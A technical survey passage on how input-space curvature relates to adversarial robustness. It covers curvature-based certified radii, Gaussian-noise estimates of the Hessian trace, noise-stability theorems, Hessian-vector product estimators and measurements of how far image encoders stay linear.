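Replacing the loss with a logit removes the error caused by the softmax. Singla and colleagues restate the theorem this way in their 2021 work on activation functions. In their version, f is a single logit, the prediction flips when f crosses zero, and ν is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of f. The logit difference in the example above has no curvature, so this version gives the exact distance at every confidence level.

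The logit version still relies on derivatives at a single point. In the earlier example of a ReLU network with a kink 0.05 away from the input, it predicts a radius of 0.22, but the boundary is at 0.11.

### Bounding the curvature over a whole region

A guarantee needs a limit on the curvature everywhere the attacker can go. Let f now be the correct class's lead over one rival class, so that the attacker has to bring f down to zero. If f has continuous second derivatives, Taylor's theorem states that

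f(x + r) = f(x) + gᵀr + ½rᵀH(ξ)r

where g and H are now the gradient and Hessian of f, and ξ is some point on the line between x and x + r. This is an exact equation. If every eigenvalue of H lies between −K and K throughout the region, the proof of the lower bound works with K in place of ν and f(x) in place of c, and no approximation remains. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give the resulting certified radius:

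(√(‖g‖² + 2K·f(x)) − ‖g‖)/K

The certified radius is the smallest of the radii computed for each rival class. For a lead of 2.2 over one rival, a gradient of length 10 and K = 10, the radius for that rival is 0.20.

The same limit can prove that an attack exists. If the attacker moves a distance α straight down the gradient, upward curvature can reduce the drop in f by at most ½Kα². Entesari and colleagues show that f must therefore reach zero within (‖g‖ − √(‖g‖² − 2K·f(x)))/K, provided the expression under the root is not negative. In the example this distance is 0.25, so the boundary lies between 0.20 and 0.25. With K = 50, the certified radius falls to 0.16 and the proof of an attack no longer applies.

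They tested both certificates on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 56.19% accuracy. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (0.14), they certified 47.16% of the test images as correct and robust. The attack certificates showed that robust accuracy was at most 49.74%. PGD gave a tighter limit of 48.46%, so here the attack certificates provided a limit without running an attack but did not narrow the range.

### Computing the limit from the weights

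The difficulty lies in finding K. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived what they describe as the first provable limits on the curvature of deep networks. They write the Hessian of a logit as a sum with one term for each hidden layer. Each term combines three factors:

- how strongly the input affects that layer, squared
- the second derivative of the activation function
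- how strongly that layer affects the logit

They bound the first and last factors by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, and the middle factor by its maximum, which is 0.096 for sigmoid and 0.77 for tanh. The resulting bound depends only on the weights and the pair of classes, so it holds for every input. It requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU.

The limit becomes very loose as layers are added. Singla and Feizi compared it with the largest eigenvalue they found on MNIST test images, using networks with two to four fully connected layers of 1,024 sigmoid units. The table shows networks trained with their own form of adversarial training, with and without a small penalty on K. The last two columns give accuracy under a PGD attack and certified accuracy, both at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

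| Layers | Penalty on K | Largest curvature found | Proven limit K | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 7.2 | 72 | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| 3 | none | 19.2 | 3,295 | 90.3% | 0% |
| 4 | none | 87.0 | 343,582 | 83.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 94.7% | 93.4% |

Without the penalty, the three-layer network withstood PGD on 90% of the images, but the method could certify none of them. A three-layer network given ordinary adversarial training against PGD reached 96.1% accuracy under attack, but the method still certified 0%. Adding the penalty made certification possible and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A curvature certificate is therefore useful mainly for networks whose training has already made K small, and provides little information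 about an existing network.

Singla and Feizi compute their certificate by finding the point x' that minimises half its squared distance from the input plus η times f(x'), rather than by using the closed formula. The squared-distance term has a curvature of 1 in every direction, which outweighs the curvature of f as long as η is small compared with 1/K. The problem is then convex, so gradient descent can find its global minimum, and each such minimum gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. If the minimum lies exactly on the boundary, it is provably the closest adversarial example. This happened for 44%, 23% and 20% of MNIST test images in networks of two, three and four layers with stronger penalties on K, and for at most 2.2% without a penalty.

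### Larger networks and smaller regions

Results on CIFAR-10 are much weaker. Singla and Feizi's fully connected networks, trained with the penalty, classified only 45% to 50% of the images correctly and certified 18% to 27% at a radius of 0.5. Entesari and colleagues extended the approach to convolutional and residual networks by bounding the curvature of a composed function from the slope and curvature bounds of its parts. Their convolutional network with 0.7 million parameters had 61.2% clean accuracy and 49.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14, while an ordinarily trained network of the same design had 80.0% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy. A fully connected network with 4 million parameters reached 62.1% clean and 52.1% certified accuracy. At three times that radius, certified accuracy fell to 17.0% for the convolutional network and 29.2% for the fully connected one.

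An attacker can only reach inputs near the original, so a limit that holds for every possible input is looser than necessary. Entesari and colleagues also compute limits that compare each point only with the input in question. For tanh at an input of 2, this lowers the limit on the slope from 1 to less than 0.582. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) bounds the Hessian over a chosen region by restricting each activation function to the range of values it can receive from that region. Singla and Feizi had tried a simpler version, which increased the average certified radius of an ordinarily trained two-layer network from 0.50 to 0.58 but barely helped deeper networks.

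One can also keep the Hessian at the input and bound how quickly it changes. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, add a term of (M/6)‖r‖³ to the quadratic approximation, where M is that bound. The theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lacks this term. In the two-class example at a probability of 0.99, M is about 96, and the cubic term lowers the radius from the false 1.08 to 0.33, which is below the true distance of 0.46.

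Entesari and Fazlyab tested their method on a controller for a four-rotor drone, a tanh network with six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and three outputs. The verifier splits the input region into smaller boxes until its bounds are tight enough. At a coarse tolerance, using the Hessian cut the number of boxes from 908,000 to 120,000 and the time from 320 to 109 seconds. At a tolerance ten times finer, it cut the number of boxes from 1.6 million to 435,000 but hardly changed the time. Splitting boxes is feasible with six inputs but not with the 150,528 of an ImageNet photograph.

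For transformers, no bound holds over all inputs, because the slope of dot-product attention grows with the square of the distance between tokens. Any certificate of this kind would have to confine the tokens to a region and then multiply bounds across layers, which is the step that made certification fail for the unpenalised four-layer networks.

Gaussian smoothing avoids this multiplication by changing the classifier. Singla and Feizi prove that averaging a network's output over Gaussian noise bounds its curvature. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proves a similar bound for any classifier smoothed this way, whatever its architecture.

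## What Gaussian noise reveals about curvature, and what it misses

Adding Gaussian noise to an input and averaging the loss gives an estimate of the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. This takes only forward passes and works even where derivatives don't exist. But the radius formulas in the previous section depend on the largest eigenvalue, and the sum can be a poor indicator of it.

### The average loss under noise

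Let d be the number of input values and ε a vector of d independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Adding σε to the input x gives noise with standard deviation σ in every input value. The quadratic approximation of the loss is then

L(x + σε) ≈ L(x) + σgᵀε + ½σ²εᵀHε

To find the average over many draws of ε, take the terms in turn. The gradient term averages to zero, because each entry of ε is as often positive as negative. In εᵀHε, the product of two different entries also averages to zero, while the square of an entry averages to 1. Only the diagonal of H remains. Its sum is the trace, tr H, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues:

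E[L(x + σε)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) tr H

The approximation is accurate only when σ is small. In the earlier two-class example with linear logits and a probability of 0.99, the trace is 0.99. At σ = 0.06, the formula predicts that noise raises the average loss by 0.0018, and the true increase is 0.0019. At σ = 0.5, it predicts 0.12, but the true increase is 0.56, because many noisy inputs land near or beyond the boundary, where the loss is no longer saturated.

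Eigenvalues of opposite sign cancel in the trace. If the only nonzero eigenvalues of H are 100 and −100, Gaussian noise leaves the average loss unchanged to second order, but an attacker can still raise the loss by moving along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 100.

### Training with noise as a penalty on slope

If noise raises the average loss in proportion to the trace, a network trained on noisy inputs should learn to keep the trace small. The expansion of the noisy loss includes a term with second derivatives of the network's output. This term has no lower bound, so it cannot serve as a training penalty by itself. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that this term vanishes at the minimum, leaving only first derivatives.

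The argument also applies to the two parts of the Hessian. With two classes, the trace of the softmax term is p(1 − p)‖w‖², where w is the gradient of the logit difference. The logit term is weighted by the model's error, p − y. If inputs like x belong to one class 80% of the time, the best network gives that class a probability of 0.8. Its errors on the individual labels then average to zero, and so does the logit term. Training with noise is then equivalent to training without noise plus a penalty of (σ²/2)p(1 − p)‖w‖², which is Bishop's result for cross-entropy, rewritten for the logits. The penalty lowers curvature by making the logits less steep.

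Bishop assumes that the noise is small, has zero mean and equal variance in every input value, and is uncorrelated between values. He also assumes the limit of a large dataset and a network flexible enough to learn the true class probabilities. These last two assumptions hold less well for image classifiers, because each training image usually has a single label, which a large network can memorise. When p is close to 1 on a training image, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the penalty is too, whatever the slope of the logits.

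The noise may also be too large for the Taylor approximation to be accurate. Noise with σ = 0.06 changes each value of a CIFAR-10 image by about 15 brightness levels and has a total length of σ√d, or about 3.3. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997) found in *Noise Injection* that the accuracy of the approximation depends on how smooth the network is globally, so whether the noise is small enough cannot be judged from derivatives at the training point.

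### Stein's identities and heat diffusion

Averages over larger noise still have an exact meaning, as properties of a different function. The smoothed loss L_σ(x) = E[L(x + σε)] is the original loss averaged over noise. Its derivatives follow from Stein's identities, which Zhu (2021), in *Hessian Estimation via Stein's Identity in Black-Box Problems*, states as

∇L_σ(x) = (1/σ) E[ε L(x + σε)]

∇²L_σ(x) = (1/σ²) E[(εεᵀ − I) L(x + σε)]

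Here I is the identity matrix. The right-hand sides contain values of the loss but no derivatives. The gradient formula comes from integration by parts, which moves the derivative from the loss to the Gaussian density. Differentiating that density multiplies it by −ε. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) derives the Hessian formula by integrating by parts twice. *Zeroth-order Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (2018) uses the Hessian formula to estimate Hessians from function values, which the next section covers.

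Zhu notes that the smoothed function has derivatives of every order even if the original is not continuous. This helps with ReLU networks. In the earlier example of a kink 0.05 away from the input, the Hessian of the logit difference m is zero at the input. With σ = 0.06, about one noise sample in five lands beyond the kink, and the smoothed version of m has a second derivative of −94 at the input. With σ = 0.01, almost no samples reach the kink, and the second derivative is only −0.003.

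Gaussian smoothing is also the solution of the heat equation, up to a change of time scale, as *Single Loop Gaussian Homotopy Method for Non-convex Optimization* (2022) points out. If the loss were a temperature at each point of input space, L_σ would be the temperature after heat had spread for a time t with σ = √(2t). Peaks cool and valleys warm at a rate set by the trace of the Hessian at that moment. This gives an exact version of the trace formula:

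E[L(x + σε)] − L(x) = ½ ∫₀^σ² tr ∇²L_√s(x) ds

The rise in average loss therefore combines the Hessian traces of the smoothed losses at every noise level from 0 to σ. It equals (σ²/2) tr H only if the trace stays the same as the smoothing increases.

Diffusion also erases fine detail. *Connecting Image Inpainting with Denoising in the Homogeneous Diffusion Setting* (2023) describes this for photographs, where diffusion removes noise but also blurs edges. If a loss has a sinusoidal ripple of wavelength ℓ, smoothing multiplies the ripple's height by exp(−2π²σ²/ℓ²). A ripple with a wavelength of 10σ keeps 82% of its height, and one with a wavelength of 2σ keeps less than 1%. The short ripples that smoothing removes can be sharply curved. One with a height of 0.1 and a wavelength of 0.01 has a peak curvature of about 39,000, but noise with σ = 0.06 effectively flattens it.

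The choice of σ is a compromise, because small noise misses kinks a short distance away and large noise averages out narrow features that an attacker could use. In high dimensions, noise that is small in each direction can still have a large total length. To keep the typical length at 0.5 for CIFAR-10, σ has to be about 0.009, or 2.3 brightness levels.

### The average direction and the worst one

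Even the exact trace does not determine the curvature in the worst direction. The earlier Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has one eigenvalue of 100 and 3,071 eigenvalues of zero. For a perturbation r of length 0.5 along the curved direction, the quadratic term ½rᵀHr is ½ × 100 × 0.25 = 12.5, more than enough to flip any prediction. For a perturbation of the same length in a random direction, the term averages 12.5/3,072, or about 0.004.

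Taking more random samples hardly improves the chance of finding the curved direction, because fewer than one random direction in ten million produces even 1% of the worst-case rise in loss. The average effect of the curvature is also hard to measure, because the gradient makes the loss vary from sample to sample. With a gradient of length 1, random perturbations of length 0.5 raise or lower the loss by about 0.009, twice the average effect of the curvature.

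A Hessian with 3,072 equal eigenvalues of 0.033 has the same trace of 100, so noise raises the average loss by the same amount, but the worst direction adds only 0.004 to the loss. The average eigenvalue equals the largest one for this network, whereas it is 3,072 times too small for the other.

A network's structure can limit how far the largest eigenvalue is from the trace. At any point where the loss Hessian of a ten-class ReLU network exists, it has no negative eigenvalues and at most nine positive ones, so the largest is between a ninth of the trace and the whole trace. A small trace therefore rules out a sharply curved direction at that point. With 1,000 classes, the largest eigenvalue can be as small as 1/999 of the trace. In networks with smooth activations or attention, negative eigenvalues can cancel positive ones in the trace, so the trace gives no upper limit on the largest eigenvalue.

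### From noise errors to the distance of the boundary

Instead of the loss, one can count how often noise changes the prediction. If the decision boundary is flat, this error rate gives the distance to it exactly. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The classifier errs when this number exceeds the distance. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write the result as

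distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the error rate, below one half, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary at 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions a typical noise sample has length 5.54, more than 20 times that distance.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD found. Most images lay close to the prediction for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with its nearest errors farther away than predicted. PGD can only overestimate the true distance, so part of that deviation could come from closer errors that the attack missed.

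One of their ImageNet examples shows that, for a single image, the formula's estimate from one kind of noise error gives no information about the boundaries with other classes. At σ = 0.08, noise turned a picture of a panda into "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which gives an estimated distance of 0.246 to the boundary with that class. A PGD attack aimed at the same class succeeded at a distance of 0.189. An attack that could target any class succeeded at 0.024, by turning the panda into an indri, a kind of lemur.

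### What a curved boundary changes

Curvature here means the curvature of the decision boundary. If the logits are linear, the boundary between two classes is flat even though the softmax loss is curved.

A small bend in the boundary has a large effect on noise errors because the noise moves the image so far. The table shows a boundary 0.23 away from a CIFAR-10 image, with noise of σ = 0.1. In the table's curved cases, the region on one side of the boundary is a ball.

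| Shape of the boundary | Noise samples misclassified | Distance the flat formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class fills a ball of radius 10 | practically none | 1.73 |
| Wrong class fills a ball of radius 100 | 0.006% | 0.38 |
| Flat | 1% | 0.23 |
| Correct class fills a ball of radius 100 | 22% | 0.08 |

A boundary with a radius of 100 would look flat at the scale of an attack, since 100 is almost twice the distance from an all-black to an all-white image. Yet the flat formula is wrong by a factor of 1.7 in one direction and 3 in the other. When the wrong class fills a ball of radius 10, noise would almost never land in it, even though it is only 0.23 away. The shift in apparent distance is roughly σ²/2 times the sum of the boundary's curvatures over all the directions along it, so what noise can detect again depends on the average curvature across those directions.

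Fawzi and colleagues proved that their √d rule holds if the boundary is flat enough. They define its curvature κ as 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it, measured at the point where that ball is smallest. For fully random noise, their theorem requires κ times the distance to the boundary to be at most 0.2/d, divided by a further constant of at least 1. At a distance of 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions, R must therefore be at least 7,680, about 140 times the diagonal of the image space. This condition is sufficient, but the rule may hold without it.

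Their measurements suggest that it often does. They tested image networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, searching for the smallest adversarial perturbation within random subspaces. For subspaces down to a hundredth of the full dimension, the average ratio of measured to predicted distance stayed between 1.00 and 1.10. They also drew two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except where those of several classes met. Each slice contained the adversarial direction and one random direction, so it would rarely have shown a bend confined to a few unusual directions.

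The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality requires no assumption about the shape of the decision boundary. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distance to an error equals this limit when the boundary is flat and is smaller for every other shape. Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies per image, attacked each with 200 steps of PGD, and found that the median distances for five networks were close to this limit.

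The inequality applies to the noisy copies, which in the CIFAR-10 example lie 5.54 away from the clean image. A high error rate under noise proves that adversarial examples exist near the noisy images, but a low error rate doesn't prove that they are absent. Neither result establishes whether there are adversarial examples near the clean image unless we also know something about the boundary's shape. Ford and colleagues report that an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one but did no better under noise, and they attribute this to a boundary that is far from flat.

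### A theorem that links noise stability to curvature

Nguyen and colleagues connect noise to the sum of squared eigenvalues, Σλ², which cannot cancel. It is also at least as large as the square of the largest eigenvalue, so a small value does limit the worst direction. Their theorem describes stability through the feature vector, the list of numbers that enters the network's last linear layer. Let η be the probability that noise moves this vector by at most δ. Let ‖W‖ be the length of the longest row of the last layer's weight matrix, and K a limit on the size of every logit. The upper bound is

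Σλ² ≤ (8/σ⁴)(η‖W‖²δ² + 4(1 − η)K²)

If noise rarely moves the features far, the curvature must be limited. For the converse, let L_out be the average loss over the noise samples that move the features by more than δ:

2Σλ² + (Σ|λ|)² ≥ (4/σ⁴)((1 − η)(L_out − L)² − σ²‖g‖²)

If the curvature is low and the gradient is small, either noise seldom moves the features by more than δ, or such moves change the loss little on average.

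Both proofs assume that the loss equals its quadratic approximation. The average squared change in loss under noise is then exactly

σ²‖g‖² + (σ⁴/4)(2Σλ² + (Σλ)²)

For the upper bound, dropping the gradient and the trace shows that Σλ² is at most 2/σ⁴ times the average squared change in the loss. The loss changes by at most twice the largest change in any logit. That logit change is at most ‖W‖δ when the features move by no more than δ, and at most 2K otherwise. The lower bound keeps only the noise samples that move the features by more than δ, and uses the fact that an average of squares is at least the square of the average.

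Taken literally, the assumptions conflict. Bounded logits mean a bounded loss, but a quadratic with any non-zero eigenvalue grows without limit, and Gaussian noise has no maximum size. The theorem therefore applies to noise small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold almost always. Stein's identity avoids this conflict for the upper bound by expressing the Hessian of the smoothed loss as an average of loss changes weighted by εεᵀ − I. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the same factor of 2/σ⁴ without the quadratic assumption. The bound is thus rigorous for the smoothed loss, which lacks detail finer than σ.

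The upper bound's usefulness depends on the factor 8/σ⁴, which is about 617,000 at σ = 0.06, the value Nguyen and colleagues used in training on CIFAR-10. Their training method aims to keep clean and noisy features within δ = 1 of each other. If it succeeds for every noise sample and ‖W‖ is 1, the bound still allows a largest eigenvalue as high as 786. For two classes, with no gradient and a starting loss near zero, the quadratic theory then guarantees a radius of only 0.042, which is less than σ. If 1% of noise samples move the features farther than δ and logits can reach 10, the limit on the eigenvalue rises to about 1,750. At σ = 0.15, the value for SVHN, the factor falls to about 15,800 and the limit of 786 falls to 126.

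Like other averages, the lower bound does not distinguish one large eigenvalue from many small ones. Suppose σ is 0.06, the gradient has length 1, and a tenth of the noise samples move the features beyond δ and raise the loss by 2 on average. The right-hand side is then about 122,000. A network with a single Hessian eigenvalue of 202 satisfies the inequality, and so does a network with 3,072 eigenvalues of 0.11, although the first would be far easier for an attacker to fool.

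### The experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with a loss that pulls together the features of both clean and noisy images in each class and pushes the class centres away from the boundaries. They compared it with ordinary training, two simpler ways of training on noise, and stability training, which pulls the features of each noisy image towards those of its clean original. The table gives test accuracy on clean images and at the highest noise levels they tried, which are higher than those used in training.

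| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, σ = 20/255 | SVHN, clean | SVHN, σ = 42/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 50.3% | 95.7% | 58.9% |
| Noisy images only | 89.6% | 87.9% | 93.4% | 90.4% |
| Clean and noisy images | 91.5% | 89.0% | 95.3% | 90.4% |
| Stability training | 91.1% | 84.6% | 96.0% | 89.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues' method | 92.7% | 89.4% | 96.1% | 90.9% |

Including noisy images in training produces nearly all of the gain under heavy noise. The new loss adds less than half a percentage point, and its clearer benefit is keeping accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from falling.

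To test the link with curvature, they estimated Σλ² at each test image from 20 random probes, then measured accuracy under noise on different shares of the images, starting with those with the lowest estimates. Accuracy fell as they included images with higher curvature, for both ordinary training and their own method, and for both uniform and Gaussian noise. They also added noise to each image ten times and grouped the images by the number of correct predictions, from 0 to 10. The number of correct predictions had a strong negative correlation with the group's average curvature.

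Both results fit the theorem, but confidence could produce much of the same pattern. Saturation flattens the loss at confident predictions, which also tend to be correct and to stay unchanged under noise. Neither test controls for confidence, and both include images that the network misclassifies without any noise. The correlation is also computed over 11 group averages, which removes the variation between individual images, so it provides little evidence of how well curvature predicts whether the network will classify a given image correctly under noise.

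Their method also gave lower curvature than ordinary training or training on clean and noisy images. That comparison leaves out the 10% of test images with the highest curvature for each network.

All of these tests use random noise. In a set of road photographs, Nguyen and colleagues hid patches, masked stripes and reduced the resolution. Their method did better than ordinary training under each change, but they did not choose the changes to fool the network. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include an adversarial attack, so the results are evidence only about noise stability.

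Ten correct predictions out of ten under noise are weak evidence of adversarial robustness. An image with a true error rate of 25% under noise would pass that test about one time in 18. If σ = 0.06 and the decision boundary is flat, such an image has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.04, a total change equal to shifting one colour value by ten brightness levels.

Ford and colleagues used 100-step PGD to attack networks trained on noise. These networks were moderately more robust than ordinary ones, but less robust than adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10, noise training raised the noise level that an image could tolerate by more than adversarial training did, but it increased the distance to the nearest error by less.

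## Estimating curvature when the Hessian is too large to compute

The radius formulas depend on the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, which an average over Gaussian noise cannot isolate. One could compute the whole matrix for a CIFAR-10 image, since it takes up only 38 MB in 32-bit numbers. The matrix takes up about 91 GB for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 input values, and about 67 TB for a 1,000-token prompt when the language model represents each token by a vector of 4,096 numbers. Practical estimators therefore rely on Hessian-vector products, which multiply the Hessian by a single direction without forming the matrix. For the 1,000-token prompt, a direction takes up just 16 MB.

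### Computing a Hessian-vector product

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes when the input moves along v. Double differentiation gives it exactly: software computes the gradient g, multiplies it by v to get the single number gᵀv, and differentiates that number with respect to the input. The alternative is to take two ordinary gradients a short distance apart and divide their difference by the step h:

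Hv ≈ (∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x))/h

If the loss is smooth, subtracting the gradient at x − hv from the gradient at x + hv and dividing by 2h is more accurate than a one-sided difference, because the error shrinks with h² instead of h.

In theory, a Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as four evaluations of the loss, or two gradients, according to a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts. With the JAX library, the product took two to three times as long as a gradient for a ResNet-34, a vision transformer and the language model BERT. With PyTorch 2.1, it took four to five times as long for the vision transformer and BERT. The benchmark differentiates with respect to the weights, but derivatives with respect to the input come from the same passes through the network.

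Someone who can query a model but not differentiate it can still estimate Hv from loss values with Stein's identity, as *Zeroth-order Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* does. This takes a very large number of samples, whereas two gradients are enough when gradients are available. In the earlier example, the CIFAR-10 Hessian has one eigenvalue of 100 and 3,071 zeros. If v points along the curved direction, sampling in pairs, at x + σε and x − σε, cancels the gradient's contribution, but it still takes about 11,500 pairs to reduce the typical error to the size of Hv, and more than a million to reduce it to 10% of that size.

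### From products to eigenvalues

A probe z is a random Gaussian vector, like ε in the previous section. Averaged over many probes, zᵀHz again gives the trace of H, and ‖Hz‖² gives the sum of squared eigenvalues, Σλ².

Power iteration instead estimates the eigenvalue of H that is largest in absolute value. It multiplies a random vector by H, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the direction of that eigenvalue, so the vector gradually lines up with it. The Lanczos algorithm uses the same products but keeps the earlier vectors and finds the best eigenvalue estimates within the space they span.

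The table applies these methods to a Hessian with eigenvalues 100, 50, −80 and 3,069 zeros. Power iteration starts from a vector with equal components along the three directions with nonzero curvature.

| Method | Quantity | True value | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of zᵀHz, 20 probes | Sum of eigenvalues | 70 | 70 ± 43 |
| Average of ‖Hz‖², 20 probes | Sum of squared eigenvalues | 18,900 | 18,900 ± 3,800 |
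| Power iteration, 5 rounds | Eigenvalue of largest size | 100 | 83 |
| Power iteration, 10 rounds | Eigenvalue of largest size | 100 | 98 |
| Lanczos, 4 steps | Highest and lowest eigenvalue | 100 and −80 | 100 and −80 |

When only one direction among thousands is curved, random sampling of the loss almost never finds it, but power iteration does so quickly. A random vector lies almost entirely in the flat directions, but multiplying it by H removes those components, so a single product points along the curved direction. Power iteration can be slower on real Hessians because their eigenvalues can lie close together. If the top two are 100 and 95, it needs about 45 rounds to shrink the second component to a tenth of the first.

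With N Gaussian probes, the standard error of the trace estimate is √(2Σλ²/N), which can exceed the trace when positive and negative eigenvalues nearly cancel. The standard error of the estimate of Σλ² is √(2Σλ⁴/N), at most √(2/N) times the true value. This limit is 32% for the 20 probes that Nguyen and colleagues used, and 14% for the 100 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used to follow curvature during training. The error approaches the limit when one eigenvalue dominates and is much smaller when many are similar, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' report that 20 probes gave stable estimates.

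The square root of Σλ² is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue. In this example it is 137, while the true value is 100. Power iteration and Lanczos approach the largest eigenvalue from below, so stopping them early makes the model look more robust than the quadratic theory implies. Power iteration can also converge to the most negative eigenvalue instead of the largest. If the −80 in the example were −120, it would converge to −120, but the radius formula uses 100. Replacing Hv with Hv + 120v fixes this by adding 120 to every eigenvalue.

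The gradient is a good starting vector because it tends to align with the top eigenvector. If v is the unit vector along the gradient, the length of Hv is at least the alignment times the largest eigenvalue. At the average alignments of 0.43 and 0.90 given earlier, a single product therefore recovers at least 43% or 90% of that eigenvalue.

### The step decides what is measured

Double differentiation gives the curvature at a point, while a gradient difference gives the average curvature over the step, including any jumps in slope. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues preferred a finite step for this reason. They describe the zero Hessian of a ReLU network's logits as a "very local" result.

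The earlier two-class ReLU example shows how much the step size matters. The probability of the correct class is 0.90, and its lead m falls at a rate of 10 until a kink at a distance of 0.05, then at a rate of 30. The boundary is 0.107 away. The table gives the curvature estimated from a gradient difference towards the boundary, and the radius the quadratic formula predicts from that curvature.

| Step h | Estimated curvature | Predicted radius |
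|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 9 | 0.27 |
| 0.04 | 11 | 0.25 |
| 0.06 | 82 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 125 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 29 | 0.17 |

If the step ends before the kink, the estimate leaves out the kink's curvature, and the predicted radius is more than twice the true distance. A step of 1 goes far past the boundary, into the region where the model is confident in the wrong class. The loss is nearly linear there, which lowers the average curvature.

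A finite step also violates the assumption behind power iteration and Lanczos that H is a fixed matrix. In the example, a step of 0.1 towards the boundary gives a curvature of 125 and the same step in the opposite direction gives 6, whereas a fixed matrix would give the same value for both. With large steps, the "largest eigenvalue" is therefore the result of a search procedure and can depend on the starting vector.

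Rounding errors limit how small the step can be. If a gradient of length 1 carries an error of 0.4%, dividing by a step of 0.01 gives a curvature error of 0.4, which is acceptable if the true value is 9. With a step of 0.001, the error grows to 4.

### How far trained image encoders stay linear

To choose a step size, it helps to know how far from an image a model's derivatives remain accurate. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues measured this distance in *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) for seven image encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector called an embedding. Three were trained on labelled images, two on images alone, and two (CLIP and SigLIP 2) on images paired with text.

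For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed the full Jacobian of the embedding with respect to the pixels. They then moved the image along 2,048 random directions and compared the embedding's actual movement with the movement the Jacobian predicted. The 17 step sizes ranged from 0.0066 to 66 grey levels, where one grey level is a root-mean-square change of 1/255 per pixel value, or an ℓ2 length of 1.52 at this resolution. They call the step size at which the linear regime ends the departure scale. At a tolerance of 10%, this is the first step size at which either the average squared movement is below 0.9 or above 1.11 times the prediction, or the average cosine between actual and predicted movement is below 0.9 (an angle of 26 degrees). On artificial encoders with known departure scales, the method was accurate to within 2%.

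The table gives median departure scales in grey levels. The leading singular direction is the one along which the Jacobian predicts the embedding will move most.

| Encoder | Random directions, 10% tolerance | Random directions, 50% tolerance | Leading singular direction, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.007 or less |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.007 or less |
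| DINOv2 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.04 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| CLIP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.007 or less |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.007 or less |

Storing an image with 256 brightness levels introduces a rounding error of about 0.29 grey levels, and for every encoder except DINOv2 the linear regime typically ends within that error. Attacks on ImageNet models commonly change pixels by up to 4 levels. Smooth perturbations did not extend the linear regime much. In the three supervised encoders, the median size at which it ended stayed between 0.07 and 0.40 grey levels for every range of spatial frequency.

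The short regime results mostly from training. Before training, the median was 0.26 grey levels for ResNet-50 but 13.2 for ConvNeXt-T and 6.9 for ViT-S/16. After training, all three medians were between 0.12 and 0.16.

Beyond the departure scale, the Jacobian's error depends on the direction. Along random directions, the embedding at first moves further than predicted. The squared movement peaks at 1.3 times the prediction for ResNet-50 and 8 times for CLIP, at step sizes between 0.66 and 3.7 grey levels, and drops below the prediction after 4 to 20 grey levels. Along the leading singular direction, where the Jacobian predicts the most movement, the embedding moves less than predicted from the start. At a step size of about one grey level, the squared movement is at most 3.2% of the prediction, so the embedding moves less than a fifth as far as predicted.

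### Adversarial training and the linear regime

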